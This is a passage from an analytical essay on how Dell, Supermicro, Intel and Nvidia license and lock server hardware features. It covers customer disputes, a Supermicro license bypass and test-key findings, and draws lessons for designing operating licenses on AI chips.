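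Customers need an active subscription for every server in a rack. If only 39 of 40 servers have one, the console treats the entire rack as unlicensed. When a subscription expires, the console disables everything the license enabled. It warns the customer three months before expiry, one month before, and at expiry. Dell's sales staff may grant a free extension.

Without the subscription, the console still detects and reports a coolant leak, but it will not turn off the pumps or shut down the equipment in sequence. If a payment lapses, or someone forgets to renew one server's license, the servers keep computing without this automatic protection for expensive hardware.

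Of the licenses that Dell installs on its controllers, this one comes closest to an operating license for AI chips. It is renewable, is tied to particular machines, and has an automatic cutoff. Unlike an operating license, it withholds only management functions, and the customer can get an extension by calling a salesperson. Dell added it to its licensing guide in February 2026, so a one-year term bought then ends in early 2027, and there is little evidence yet of how customers respond when it expires.

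### How well the license check holds

There is little good public evidence on whether people get around the iDRAC license check. Dell does not publish estimates of unlicensed use. Claims by hobbyists and sellers of cheap licenses are hard to verify because a buyer cannot tell whether a stranger's license file is genuine or forged.

According to Dell's documents, the iDRAC controller rejects a genuine license file that Dell issued for another server, so customers cannot share files the way HPE customers can share keys. The controller accepts a trial license only once per product, so an owner cannot keep renewing a free trial. It also logs each license import and deletion, which helps an auditor who can read the log.

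Someone trying to avoid paying would have to forge a license file or alter the firmware that checks it. Dell's XML file has room for a full digital signature, unlike HPE's 25-character key, and Dell's root of trust is meant to stop altered firmware from running. It is unclear whether anyone has defeated either protection on a current controller. The incentive to try has grown since 2023, when the Enterprise upgrade cost $489, but it is probably still too small to tempt most companies, which depend on Dell for support and would be breaking a contract.

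### The 2010 block on other makers' drives

Customers mostly tolerated the paid tiers, but they reacted very differently in 2010, when Dell restricted which drives they could use in their own servers. Since 2006, Dell's cards for combining several drives into one storage volume had only notified customers about non-Dell drives. The firmware of the new cards, the PERC H700 and H800, blocked those drives altogether.

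A customer noticed the block in Dell's product guide, which listed it among the new features. On January 7, 2010, he asked in the Dell forum thread *Upcoming PERC H700 and PERC H800 Cards* what he should do if a server failed and he had no Dell drives at hand. Dell defended the block as a matter of reliability. It argued that storage vendors commonly support only drives they have tested, and that manufacturers apply the same standard in slightly different ways.

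One frequent contributor to *Dell certified drives only with PERC H700?* (2010), another thread on the forum, accepted this reasoning, agreeing that Dell could not work out why a server had crashed if a drive did not support the card's commands. But the contributor objected to Dell's prices, which were two to four times what the same drive cost elsewhere.

Others thought that reliability was a pretext. In *Upcoming PERC H700 and PERC H800 Cards*, IT consultant Tom Shubert wrote that he had put business-class Seagate drives in a new server and the card blocked them. Dell's support staff told him that the card would work only with Dell-branded disks. He replied that the card was a relabeled LSI product, that the disk in his server was a relabeled Samsung, and that Dell's website had not warned him. He planned to stop buying Dell for several dozen clients. He and other customers also accused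 Dell's moderators of deleting posts.

The dispute soon spread beyond Dell's forum. *Now Not Certified HDDs Cannot Be Used* (Maleval, 2010) reported it in the storage trade press. In *Third-party drives not permitted on new Dell servers?* (2010), Creager told a mailing list for builders of computing clusters that his university group had discussed the block. He called it a show-stopper and said he might still order Dell servers, but never again with Dell's storage card. In June another customer wrote on Dell's forum that he had been about to order a batch of servers but no longer would. A contributor whose company had support contracts with Dell expected no trouble for his own firm but thought small shops would suffer.

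Dell lifted the block within about six months. It told customers in April that an update would do this, and released the update on July 6 as firmware version 12.3.0-0032. A Dell employee confirmed the change on the forum the following February. The card still logged other makers' drives as not certified, according to a contributor to *Dell certified drives only with PERC H700?*. In 2014 a customer claimed that later firmware had restored the block, but this is unconfirmed. In October 2025 a Dell moderator wrote in *Perc H700 Drive support* that Dell does not block other makers' drives.

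These threads attract people with a grievance, so they do not show how many sales Dell lost. The dispute resembles the one over HP's firmware updates in 2014, since both companies put a new condition on something that customers regarded as part of owning a server. HP kept most of its policy, while Dell dropped the block completely. Dell's customers may have had more leverage because they could easily buy a storage card or a server from someone else, and many of them were small buyers who had chosen Dell for its price.

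### AMD processors locked to Dell boards

Dell also restricts a much more expensive part, the processor, and this has caused less protest. AMD's EPYC server processors have a security feature called Platform Secure Boot. Before the main cores run the startup firmware, a small security processor on the chip can check that the server maker signed it. The server's firmware records whose signature to accept by burning a fingerprint of the maker's public key into fuses on the chip, which are tiny circuit elements that change permanently when a current passes through them. Afterward, the processor starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature from that maker.

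In 2020 ServeTheHome reported that Dell was using this feature in its EPYC servers and that a processor that had run in one would not start in another maker's board. The processor can still move to another compatible Dell server, because the fuses identify Dell rather than an individual server's service tag. The feature serves a security purpose, since the server refuses to start if an intruder has replaced its startup firmware with an altered version. The vendor lock results from how this check works, whether or not Dell also finds it commercially useful.

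There is less evidence about customers' reactions to the processor lock than to the drive block. Complaints have come mainly from people who buy used processors or build their own servers, and sellers of used EPYC chips often state whether a chip is locked. A company that buys complete servers from Dell and retires them whole would probably never notice the lock. Dell does not appear to have stopped locking processors, and it could not unlock those it has already locked.

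A license file is much easier to correct than a blown fuse, which nobody, including Dell and AMD, can reset. The owner can delete the file, Dell can issue a new one or reassign the old one to another server, and a firmware update can change what the controller accepts. The drive block was also in firmware, so a single update could remove it from cards that customers already owned. If Dell had enforced the block with fuses, its July 2010 policy change would not have helped anyone who already owned a card.

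Fuses are harder to get around than a license check in the controller's firmware. The processor checks the startup firmware before any software under the owner's control can run, so the server will not start if the owner alters that firmware. However, a fused key is difficult to replace. Someone who stole Dell's private signing key could sign firmware for every processor locked to it, and Dell could switch to a new key only if the chips had spare fuses for one.

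A fuse also cannot hold terms that change. It can record whose firmware a chip accepts, but a server's license tier, owner and expiry date may change during its life, and a new license file can carry the new values. A designer could use both methods by fusing the vendor's key into the chip and using that key to check replaceable license files.

Licenses and processor locks also affect the second-hand market differently. A Dell server keeps its Enterprise license when it is resold whole, which if anything raises its price. A processor locked to Dell is worth less because only owners of Dell servers can use it. The buyer cannot see the fuses that lock it and may discover the lock only when a server from another maker fails to start. Dell can sometimes help the second owner of a licensed server by issuing a new file, but it has no similar remedy for the buyer of a locked processor, who has to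 find a Dell server for it or resell it.

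## Supermicro: paying to update firmware remotely

Supermicro, a Californian maker of servers and server boards, gives away the remote screen and virtual media, which HPE and Dell sell. But for years it charged for installing new startup firmware (the BIOS) through the controller, which they include in the price of the server. *Licencje Supermicro SFT-OOB-LIC i SFT-DCMS-Single*, Fischer's comparison in Polish from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists two more functions that needed a license, sending logs to another machine and using Redfish, a standard interface through which scripts control servers.

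Supermicro calls the license SFT-OOB-LIC. OOB stands for out-of-band, meaning through the controller instead of the server's operating system. The license is cheap compared with HPE's and Dell's. A reseller's page, *Supermicro OOB BIOS Management 1 Node English SFT-OOB-LIC*, lists it at €46.37 for one and €37.10 each for 100 or more. Licenses for 500 boards would cost €18,550, compared with a list price of $199,500 for iLO Advanced on 500 HPE servers.

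Supermicro has since built a range of tiers around this license. The more expensive license includes the cheaper one, so a customer never needs to buy both.

| Tier | License | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Setup and monitoring tools |
| Basic | SFT-OOB-LIC | Remote BIOS management and system updates |
| Advanced | SFT-DCMS-SINGLE | A console for managing many servers, power management, plug-ins for other companies' software |
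| Enterprise | SFT-DCMS-SINGLE and SFT-SDDC-SINGLE | The full version of Supermicro's management platform for large data centers |

### How a board accepts a key

According to Supermicro's *OOB Key Activation Guide*, each key works on only one motherboard, because Supermicro ties it to the network address of that board's controller. (This is the MAC address, which is unrelated to the message authentication codes described earlier.) The key never expires, but it presumably does not work on a replacement board, which has a different address.

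On older boards, the administrator types a 24-character key into the controller's web page. On newer boards, the administrator uploads a text file. The sample file in the guide contains the license's name, a creation date of April 2020 and a 344-character signature, which encodes 2,048 bits, a common length for a digital signature. The file has no network address, so the controller probably supplies its own when it checks the signature.

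To license a fleet, the administrator lists the address and password of every controller in one file and the licenses in another, in the same order, then runs a single command. Boards of the 12th generation and later also accept a license through Redfish.

### The dispute of 2018

In December 2013, a member of a mailing list for the OmniOS operating system wrote that remote updating was useful but not worth paying for, and asked how hard it was to update the BIOS by hand. Wesolowski (2013) replied in *Supermicro IPMI based BIOS update*, asking whether the member meant one system or 1,000 and calling network updates an essential feature. In *ipmi access*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Drake (2014) expected customers to revolt if Supermicro began charging for things that had been free.

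The question became more pressing in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that could let a malicious program infer data from memory it wasn't allowed to read. In *Security Vulnerabilities Regarding Side Channel Speculative Execution*, Supermicro told customers that they might need to update both the operating system and the BIOS, which carries corrections to the processor's internal code.

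Supermicro published the BIOS files for free, and an owner without a license could install them by starting the server from a DOS disk or flash drive. TinkerTry's *Supermicro Xeon D SuperServer BIOS 1.3 released*, from a site popular with owners of small Supermicro servers, covered a March 2018 update that mostly dealt with Spectre. It described the flash drive as the method anybody could use immediately. Updating through the web page was "slicker", but the owner first had to wait about a day for a key. After more than a dozen BIOS upgrades on two machines, the site's writer called the key modestly priced in *Supermicro Xeon D SuperServer BIOS 2.0 and IPMI 3.68 released*.

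Peter Kleissner was quoted 25 euros for a license, with an estimated two-week delivery, and objected to paying to fix a new product. Kleissner (2018) wrote that the only free alternative was to "time-travel to 1995 and boot from a DOS disk". In May 2018 he published a way around the license check. Boards from 2013 to 2018 relied on one shared secret, so disclosing it defeated the check on all of them.

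### One secret for a whole fleet

Supermicro tied each key to one board, so a customer could not buy one key and enter it on 500 machines. HPE does not tie its volume keys this way. Tying keys to boards gave no protection once outsiders could make their own keys, which is the weakness of any shared secret compared with a signature.

Because the boards shared a secret, one person did the work once and everyone else could benefit without his skill or access to any board but their own. Separate secrets would have limited the damage to one board at a time.

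Supermicro also had no easy way to recover. HPE can block a leaked key in a later firmware version, though this causes some trouble for the customer who bought it. Blocking individual Supermicro keys would have been useless because anyone could make more, so the company would have had to replace the secret through a controller update. Owners who had avoided paying would have had no reason to install that update, and it could have invalidated the keys of those who had paid. It is unconfirmed whether Supermicro ever changed the secret on boards it had already sold. The activation guide still describes the 24-character keys, which are too short to hold an ordinary signature.

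The license was still being sold in June 2019, a year after Kleissner's disclosure. *Getting started with OOB and remote BIOS Updates* (2019), a tutorial from the British distributor Boston, told customers to contact Boston's sales team for a license before updating the BIOS remotely. Nobody has published an estimate of how many owners used the bypass. Companies that have auditors and want to stay on good terms with a supplier may well have kept paying, as HPE's volume customers apparently do.

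A vendor can tolerate that outcome because it loses a few tens of euros on each unlicensed board. But an operating license for AI chips is meant to bind buyers who do not want to comply. If the chips shared one secret, a single disclosure would let anyone run them without a license, and the licensing authority might not learn how many chips were unlicensed.

Supermicro had a similar weakness outside licensing. Supermicro (2023) disclosed that controllers on some boards from several generations protected their configuration files with encryption keys written into the firmware. An attacker could use this to create a malicious configuration file and run commands on the controller. Supermicro rated the problem high severity and released new firmware.

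### Charging for the way to install a fix

HP's 2014 policy restricted access to firmware files, although security patches stayed free. Supermicro gave the files to everyone and charged for the convenience of installing them remotely, so it could fairly say that it had denied nobody the Spectre fix.

That answer did little to help a company with hundreds of servers, because someone had to restart each machine from a special disk and attend to it until the update finished. Supermicro's free virtual media, which lets an administrator attach a disk image remotely, might have saved a trip to the data center but not the labor on each machine. With the license, a script could do that work. It's unclear how many Supermicro servers stayed vulnerable because their owners would neither pay for the license nor do the updates by hand.

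Kleissner's objection was only partly about money, since 25 euros is less than the cost of an hour of most administrators' time. His new product had a security flaw he had not caused, and repairing it in a reasonable way meant paying a fee and waiting two weeks. This gave a paying customer, who would never have bothered to steal a management function, a reason to study the license check and look for a way around it.

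He does not seem to have been typical. TinkerTry's author was content with the same license, and there is little sign of the broad anger that HP faced in 2014 or Dell in 2010. Those customers had to act in large numbers to put pressure on the vendor, whereas Supermicro's use of a shared secret meant that one annoyed customer with the right skills could get around the license.

This is a good argument for keeping security updates outside any lock on AI chips. Otherwise, an operator whose license has lapsed or is awaiting renewal would have an honest reason to break the lock, and could publish the method, believing this would help others protect their machines.

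### What Supermicro changed later

The charge for remote updates outlasted the dispute by some years. It also affected other people's software. The open-source program fwupd installs firmware updates for many makers' hardware on Linux. According to fwupd's *Supermicro BMC License*, it can update some X10 boards and all X11 and H12 boards through Redfish only if the owner has bought a license, and otherwise marks the device as missing one. (In Supermicro's names, X stands for boards with Intel processors, H for boards with AMD processors, and the number for the generation.)

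Supermicro dropped the license requirement for remote BIOS updates with its X12 boards. Its *X12 AMI BIOS Upgrade README*, last updated in March 2021, states that owners need no license to update remotely, whether from the command line or through the controller's web page. The instructions for a 2023 update package repeat that the license is "no longer required" for this purpose. *SuperServer Automation Assistant*, Supermicro's page for its current update tool, lists standard updates as free for X12, H12 and later boards.

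Owners of older boards apparently still have to pay, because Supermicro's online store lists remote BIOS updates as a benefit of the license for X10 and X11 boards. The store advertises "No more dealing with long wait times" and promises a key within an hour of payment.

Supermicro has not publicly linked the change to the 2018 dispute, and there is a plausible technical reason for it. On the X12 boards that the 2021 instructions cover, the controller carries out every BIOS update, including those started on the server itself, and the flash utility for earlier boards no longer works. If Supermicro had required a license for all updates through the controller, owners without one could not have updated the BIOS at all.

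Signed license files address the weakness behind the 2018 bypass more directly, because newer boards need to hold only a public key. Supermicro also began signing the firmware itself. According to Supermicro's *Security functionality to cryptographically sign the BMC Firmware and BIOS*, signing covers the controller firmware of all X12 products and is optional on existing systems. Customers who switch it on cannot return to older, unsigned versions, which Supermicro acknowledges is a problem for those who have standardized on one version.

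### A test key in the root of trust

Once a vendor signs its licenses and firmware, the security of both depends on how well it protects its private keys. *Repeatable Failures* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, presents evidence that Supermicro had not been careful enough. Supermicro's controller firmware contained a certificate named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". Developers use test keys to try out a signing system and normally replace them before a product ships.

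The controller on the board that Binarly examined starts in three steps. Code fixed in the chip checks a small first program, which checks a larger one, which checks the rest of the firmware. In the later steps, the controller tries more than one public key and accepts the firmware if any matches. Binarly ran the firmware in an emulator and confirmed that the test key was one of these keys. It had no physical board, so it could not examine the code fixed in the chip. But it found firmware for other boards in which Supermicro had signed the first program with the test key, which suggests that those chips accept the key too. Binarly listed 28 affected board models.

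An attacker with the private half of the test key and administrator access to a controller could install altered firmware that the controller would accept as genuine. An owner already has administrator access, so an owner with that key could also install firmware without a license check. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10, but reports that Binarly had not found the private key in circulation.

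Binarly reported the problem on June 5, 2024, and Supermicro declined the report on July 2. In a statement that Binarly published that September, Supermicro argued that the test key cannot bypass the production key's check, because its products check the whole firmware image with the production key before using the test key on any part. It also said that it strictly controls access to the test key and that the key meets the standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

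In the slides *PKfail*, Binarly researchers Matrosov and Pagani (2024) accepted the claims that the key had not leaked and that it met the standard. They thought the extra check of the whole image was possible, but that only the contents of the chip's permanent memory could confirm or rule it out. They did not believe that Supermicro guarded the test key as carefully as its production key. The production key appeared to come from a hardware security module, a device that prevents private keys from being copied out, while the test key probably did not. The test key's certificate was also valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production key's.

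Supermicro's defense may be correct, and nobody has shown a working attack. Still, outsiders have to take the company's word for both the extra check and the handling of the key. On boards where the test key was not fixed in the chip, removing it from new firmware would have been a simple precaution. When Matrosov and Pagani checked again for *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), the latest firmware for the listed boards still contained the test key, and Supermicro still used it to sign parts of the image.

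Their survey also gives reasons to take the risk of a leak seriously. In 2022 someone put six private keys on a public website, affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Five of the keys were for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's startup firmware. In 2023 a ransomware gang released four more Boot Guard keys, affecting 116 devices from the computer maker MSI. Manufacturers fuse a fingerprint of the Boot Guard key into the hardware, so they cannot easily replace a leaked key, and some of the firmware they released in 2025 still relied on leaked keys.

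A vendor can limit the damage from a leaked key by using more keys, but then it has more to protect. For Secure Boot, another check on startup software, Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different master keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2024, six in Acer's and four in Supermicro's. Supermicro has fewer keys to protect than Lenovo, but each leaked key would expose a larger share of its machines.

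Good key management is also not enough if the code that checks signatures has flaws. In September 2025 Binarly reported two new flaws in Supermicro's controllers. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware*, attackers could exploit inconsistencies in how the controller validated firmware to bypass Supermicro's fix for an earlier flaw.

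## Intel On Demand and Nvidia virtual GPU licenses: paying to unlock processors

HPE, Dell and Supermicro sell licenses for the management controller, and a server without a license still runs its workload at full speed. In January 2023 Intel introduced similar licensing for the main processor. Intel On Demand, originally named Software Defined Silicon, let customers pay to switch on circuits already present in their Xeon server processors. Intel offered it on the fourth and fifth Xeon generations (code-named Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids) but not the sixth.

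### What Intel locked

Most of the locked circuits were accelerators, which do one kind of task faster or with less power than the processor's general-purpose cores. The table lists each one with the license that unlocked it.

| Function | What it does | License |
|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Compresses and encrypts data | Communications and Storage Suite |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes work among the cores | Communications and Storage Suite |
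| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves data between memory, storage and network | Larger bundles of both suites |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries | Analytics Suite |
| Software Guard Extensions (SGX) | Keeps a program's data in encrypted memory | SGX 512, which raises the limit to 512 GB |
| Virtual RAID on CPU | Combines several drives into one volume | Separate licenses, fifth generation only |

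According to HPCwire, 36 of the 52 processors Intel announced at launch supported On Demand, at prices from $624 to $10,710. Each model came with a set number of accelerators enabled, and a license enabled more. Supermicro's *Intel Built-In Accelerators* lists four bundles, each at extra cost. The smallest analytics bundle unlocks one analytics accelerator and the largest unlocks four.

An On Demand license could unlock only features already built into the chip. Intel's largest fifth-generation chips have up to four of each accelerator, while the smallest have no QuickAssist or load balancer, according to an Intel support page. Intel also did not offer On Demand on its Xeon Max processors, which it made for supercomputers. Jim McGregor of the research firm Tirias told HPCwire that supercomputer buyers treat accelerators as a core part of the system.

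Customers could pay in two ways, which Intel called activation and consumption. Activation was a single payment for a permanent license, which the factory could install or the customer could add later. Under consumption, the customer switched functions on and off and paid for use. Supermicro sold only activation, Lenovo sold both, and HPE sold only consumption, through its GreenLake service.

Metered payment suits a provider that still manages the machine, because someone has to collect the usage readings. McGregor thought cloud companies could easily charge this way, but HPCwire pointed out that Intel might have no access to servers in a customer's building.

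Intel argued that buyers often don't know on the first day whether their programs will use an accelerator, since software takes time to adapt. Intel senior fellow Ronak Singhal presented On Demand as a way for customers to avoid paying for something they would never use. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* reproduces an Intel statement that customers had also asked to move spending from upfront purchases to running costs.

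### From the order to the restart

Lenovo began selling the licenses in August 2023, according to Lenovo Press (2023), about seven months after Intel launched the processors. Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) explains that when a customer orders a license with a new server, the factory or a reseller activates the functions before delivery.

Buying later took more work. Suppose an administrator wants the analytics accelerators on a server with two processors. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* gives the procedure:

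1. She orders the upgrade and receives an authorization code by email.
2. She reads the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), a serial number unique to each processor, through the server's management controller.
3. On Lenovo's website she enters the code, the server's model and serial number, and the PPIN. The site generates an activation key for her to download.
4. She uploads the key through the management controller, which passes it to the processor. If she has bought several keys over time, she must install them in the order in which she acquired them.
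5. She cuts the server's power and restores it, and the new functions become available.

All processors in a server must have the same On Demand functions, so the owner of a two-processor server has to license both. A fleet of 500 such servers would involve 1,000 PPINs and 500 restarts. Lenovo provides scriptable commands that remove most of the typing, but not the restarts. A Dell controller license takes effect while the server keeps running, whereas an On Demand license requires the owner to stop the workload or move it elsewhere.

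If someone uploads a key made for another processor, the controller reports an invalid PPIN. The key is tied to the processor's number, much as Dell's licenses are tied to a service tag. Lenovo's list of error messages also includes one for a processor that has run out of memory for licenses.

After the restart, the administrator can export a state report and upload it to Lenovo's website. Lenovo's sample report is a short file with the processor's PPIN, a timestamp, a count of licenses waiting to take effect, and the state certificate, which is the processor's record of its licenses. Lenovo says it uses these reports "to calibrate the current state" of the processors. It marks the upload as optional, so its records could differ from what customers were running.

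### Moving a license to a replacement processor

When a processor fails, the customer can move its functions to the replacement. This requires reading the old processor's PPIN before removing it, reading the replacement's PPIN after installing it, and entering both on Lenovo's website. The site then issues a new key for the replacement, and the customer installs the key as before.

Like exporting a Dell license, this works best if the owner has prepared by recording each processor's PPIN before the failure. The PPIN may be unreadable on a processor that has failed completely.

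Lenovo's procedure does not disable the old processor. Lenovo assumes it is defective, but a customer could enter the PPIN of a working one and, unless the website rejects it, end up with two licensed processors for one payment. Dell's license transfers have the same weakness. Lenovo could notice the duplicate if the customer uploaded state reports from both processors, but a customer doing this on purpose would not upload both.

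### How the processor checks a license

Intel has published a set of technical documents on how its processors handle licenses. Intel (2022) describes a "mailbox", a 1,024-byte area through which software exchanges messages with the licensing hardware. Either the operating system or the management controller can use it, but the startup firmware can block the operating system's access.

The software first sends a certificate that identifies the key used to sign licenses, then sends the license. The processor's license memory holds the licenses and a 384-bit fingerprint of the server maker's signing key. Each license contains its own identifier, the PPIN of the processor it is for, a code for one-time or metered payment, and codes for the functions it unlocks.

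This combination appears to be the strongest among the designs covered so far. It pairs a digital signature, which Supermicro's older boards lacked, with the kind of binding Dell uses. The check also runs in the processor, where someone who alters the management controller's firmware can't reach it.

The processor counts failed attempts to install a license and limits them between power cycles. This slows guessing, though guessing a modern signature would be hopeless anyway. The processor also tracks the licenses in its memory with a counter that only goes up, which would make it harder to hide that a license was once present.

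The processor's licensing memory can be updated only a limited number of times, and the processor raises a warning at 50, 75 and 90 percent of that limit. Intel gives no figure for the limit. A few permanent purchases over a processor's life would hardly approach it, but weekly license renewals would mean 52 updates a year. A chip with a renewable license would probably have to store the license in memory that does not wear out.

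### State and meter certificates

A processor with On Demand can produce two records that resemble those in some proposals for governing AI chips. The state certificate lists every license on the processor, with its identifier, its type and the functions it covers. The meter certificate gives the PPIN, then a master counter of how long the processor has had power, then a separate counter for each metered function. The master counter never goes down, and all the counters measure time in seconds by default.

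Take two readings of a counter, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let $u$ be the length of one unit in milliseconds. The hours between the readings are

$$h = \frac{(c_2 - c_1)\,u}{3{,}600{,}000}.$$

Suppose that over a month, with $u = 1000$, the master counter rises by 2,592,000 and the counter for the analytics accelerators by 648,000. The processor had power for all 720 hours of the month, and the provider would bill for 180 hours of analytics. Intel's documents do not specify whether a function that is switched on but idle adds to its counter.

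Running totals are harder to evade than monthly reports. If the function counters also only go up, a customer gains nothing by skipping the February report, because the March reading includes February's use. A customer who stops reporting for good can still hide any use after the last report, and the counters cannot show whether the owner has scrapped the processor or hidden it.

The counters also record only how long a function was available or in use, not what data it handled or for whom. That is enough for billing and protects the customer's privacy, but an overseer would need different measurements to tell an AI training run from other work.

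Neither the state certificate nor the meter certificate has a field for a cryptographic signature in the layouts Intel published. A verifier can instead check them through attestation, on processors that support it. The verifier reads the processor's identity certificate and sends a challenge, which the processor signs with its private key. The verifier then requests measurements, and the processor returns a hash of the memory that holds each certificate. It signs the hashes if the verifier requests it. An edited copy of either certificate would not match its hash.

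Intel designed this exchange to take place inside the server, with the server's own root of trust issuing the challenge. Its documents don't describe how a remote party would take part. An outside overseer would need a way to send the challenge and receive the answer over the network, and some assurance that the owner had presented every processor. Lenovo's sample state report has no separate field for a signed hash, so it's unclear whether Lenovo could have detected an edited report.

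### The reception, in 2010 and again in 2022

Intel had tried a simpler version of the idea on home computers. In 2010 it charged owners of the Pentium G6951, a cheap desktop processor, $50 to unlock an extra megabyte of cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets one core run two tasks at once. The Intel Upgrade Service, which TechPowerUp recalled when the first software for the Xeon version appeared, sold buyers a code that unlocked these functions already on the chip. According to HPCwire, consumers reacted badly, and Intel soon dropped the service.

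The server version drew criticism before processors that used it went on sale. When Intel introduced the service in late 2022, Computing's *Intel introduces pay-as-you-go server chip service* noted that prices were not public. HPCwire asked in January 2023 how customers would pay and got no answer.

ServeTheHome's reviewer found the idea intriguing but objected that Intel was not selling the locked processors at a discount. He compared this to charging a premium for a razor because it can use premium blades. He thought Intel had conceived the plan when it had more than 97 percent of the server market. Launching it against a strong competitor, he argued, would raise revenue from existing customers but risk pushing some of them to AMD, which did not charge extra for functions on its chips.

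The comments below the review were harsher. One reader compared On Demand to the heated seats that BMW installed in cars and then offered as a paid service in some countries. Another worried that Intel might refuse to renew a subscription. Buyers of AI chips that need a license to operate would have more reason to worry about this. A more constructive reader suggested that Intel enable one accelerator of each kind on every processor and charge only for extra ones. Customers would then have had working software before deciding whether to pay.

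Joseph Byrne, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, expected loud complaints about Intel On Demand but did not think they would decide the outcome. In *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, he wrote that On Demand was likely to fade away because of administrative overhead. He argued that small buyers would not bear the cost of managing the licenses, and that large buyers, who could spread it over many servers, had no need to upgrade later.

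### What Intel did and what the press concluded

Byrne's forecast seems to have been right about the result. According to TechSpot, Intel archived the public code repository for On Demand on November 10, 2025, so it remains readable but accepts no further changes. Phoronix, a Linux news site, noticed this later and found that Intel had also removed most of its web pages about On Demand. Killian added in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that the newer Xeon 6 and Xeon 600 processors lack On Demand.

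Intel made no announcement. The headlines reporting that it had killed the program are inferences from these actions, of which archiving the repository is the weakest evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes the repository as holding the software needed for On Demand, but an available copy contains only documentation, which programmers can still use. Intel had contributed the Linux software separately. Archiving was also common at Intel at the time, and Tom's Hardware also reports that the company deprecated or abandoned dozens of repositories from late 2025.

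The missing support in Xeon 6 is much better evidence, because Intel had to decide whether to include it when planning those products. Lisa Spelman, who ran the Xeon business, had said in early 2023 that On Demand would continue to evolve in later generations, so ending it for new processors went against Intel's stated plan.

Intel On Demand had not ended for older processors. Intel last reviewed its support page on the fifth-generation accelerators on February 9, 2026, three months after it archived the repository, and the page still lists them as available through On Demand. The processor itself stores one-time licenses, so those should keep working whatever Intel does. But a replacement processor needs a new key, so if the server makers closed their license websites, an owner who replaced a processor could lose a function they had paid to keep permanently.

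Even without On Demand, Intel can still sell processors with some circuits disabled. Chipmakers have long disabled parts of a chip in cheaper models, as Byrne noted, without offering any way to turn them on. A customer who buys a cheaper processor and later needs another accelerator may have to replace the chip.

### Why On Demand failed

Commentators have offered three reasons, and none of them has published sales figures to test against.

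Byrne's argument about administrative burden fits Lenovo's procedure, with its serial numbers and restarts, but that burden alone cannot explain Intel On Demand's failure. Dell's customers go through nearly the same steps for iDRAC licenses, and Dell still sells them after raising its prices. On Demand customers could also avoid the paperwork by having the factory activate the functions.

The difference is probably that administrators could use a remote console as soon as they bought it, whereas owners who unlocked an accelerator gained nothing until their software could use it. That might require new versions of programs they did not write. One ServeTheHome reader called this a self-fulfilling failure because developers had less reason to support accelerators that many customers had not unlocked, and customers had less reason to unlock accelerators that few programs used.

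TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades*, which credits an earlier item, blames the end of Intel On Demand on large cloud operators, saying they showed little interest in paying extra for hardware they already owned. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator* likewise says the fee made little sense to companies operating at that scale. Neither source names a cloud company, quotes a buyer or gives a number. The claim is plausible, since companies that buy processors by the hundred thousand can specify what they want in advance and negotiate the price. This explanation is closer to Byrne's view that they did not need the service than to an organized refusal.

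Resentment at paying twice is the best documented of the three and the easiest to overrate. Tom's Hardware calls it the main concern among server customers, and it recurs in the readers' comments. However, people who comment on hardware news rarely sign server contracts, and HPE's customers make the same complaint about iLO but keep buying it.

The complaint that customers paid twice was fair if Intel sold the locked processors without a discount, as ServeTheHome said it did. If Intel charged less for them, the later license was a deferred part of the purchase price. Intel did not publish license prices, which made it hard for buyers to tell and probably encouraged people to assume the worst.

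I think these accounts leave out competition, which would have made each of the other problems worse. A customer who disliked Intel's terms could buy AMD processors or do the same work on a separate card. ServeTheHome thought QuickAssist in particular faced strong competition from such cards. By contrast, a Dell server owner who wants a graphical console through the built-in controller has to buy it from Dell.

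There is no sign that anyone broke the lock. Killian hoped that somebody would find a way to unlock the processors once Intel stopped supporting them, which suggests that he knew of no existing way. The lack of a known break is weak evidence that the lock was strong, since few people wanted the functions badly enough to try to break it.

### Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses

Nvidia has charged for GPU virtualization since the mid-2010s and has a license server for it. In the comments on Tom's Hardware's article about the end of Intel On Demand, one reader wrote that even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not charging for functions this way, and another corrected them by pointing to the license server.

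Companies often run many virtual machines, each with its own operating system, on one physical server. Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets those machines share a graphics processor, so that a dozen engineers can each use a design program on a remote desktop while one card renders the graphics. Customers buy the card outright but need a software license to share it among virtual machines, usually one for each user or machine active at the same time.

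Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses are kept on a license server, not in the hardware. The customer sets up the server, either as a cloud service run by Nvidia or on her own network, and uses Nvidia's licensing portal to assign it the licenses she has bought. She then copies a small file into each virtual machine so that Nvidia's driver can find the server. When a machine starts, its driver borrows a license from the server for a limited time, normally a day. The driver renews the license while the machine runs and returns it when the machine shuts down. If the machine crashes, the license expires when its time runs out.

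This solves the counting problem with HPE's volume keys. Nvidia's license server hands out every license, so a company that owns 100 cannot use them on 101 machines at once. The licenses are not tied to particular hardware, so replacing a failed card or server requires no paperwork.

A virtual machine without a license starts at full capability, but after about 20 minutes the driver caps how many frames per second it can draw. After a day without a license, the cap falls to roughly three frames per second, which makes a desktop almost unusable. The driver also blocks CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has changed the exact limits between versions. Full performance returns once the machine obtains a license.

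The stages give an administrator time to repair a fault before users lose their work. If the license server fails, machines that already hold a license keep running until it expires, and new ones get 20 minutes before the limits begin. Designers of operating licenses for AI chips would face the same choice between a hard stop and a gradual one. A gradual limit does less harm to an honest operator whose renewal is late, but it also gives a dishonest one some useful running time after every restart.

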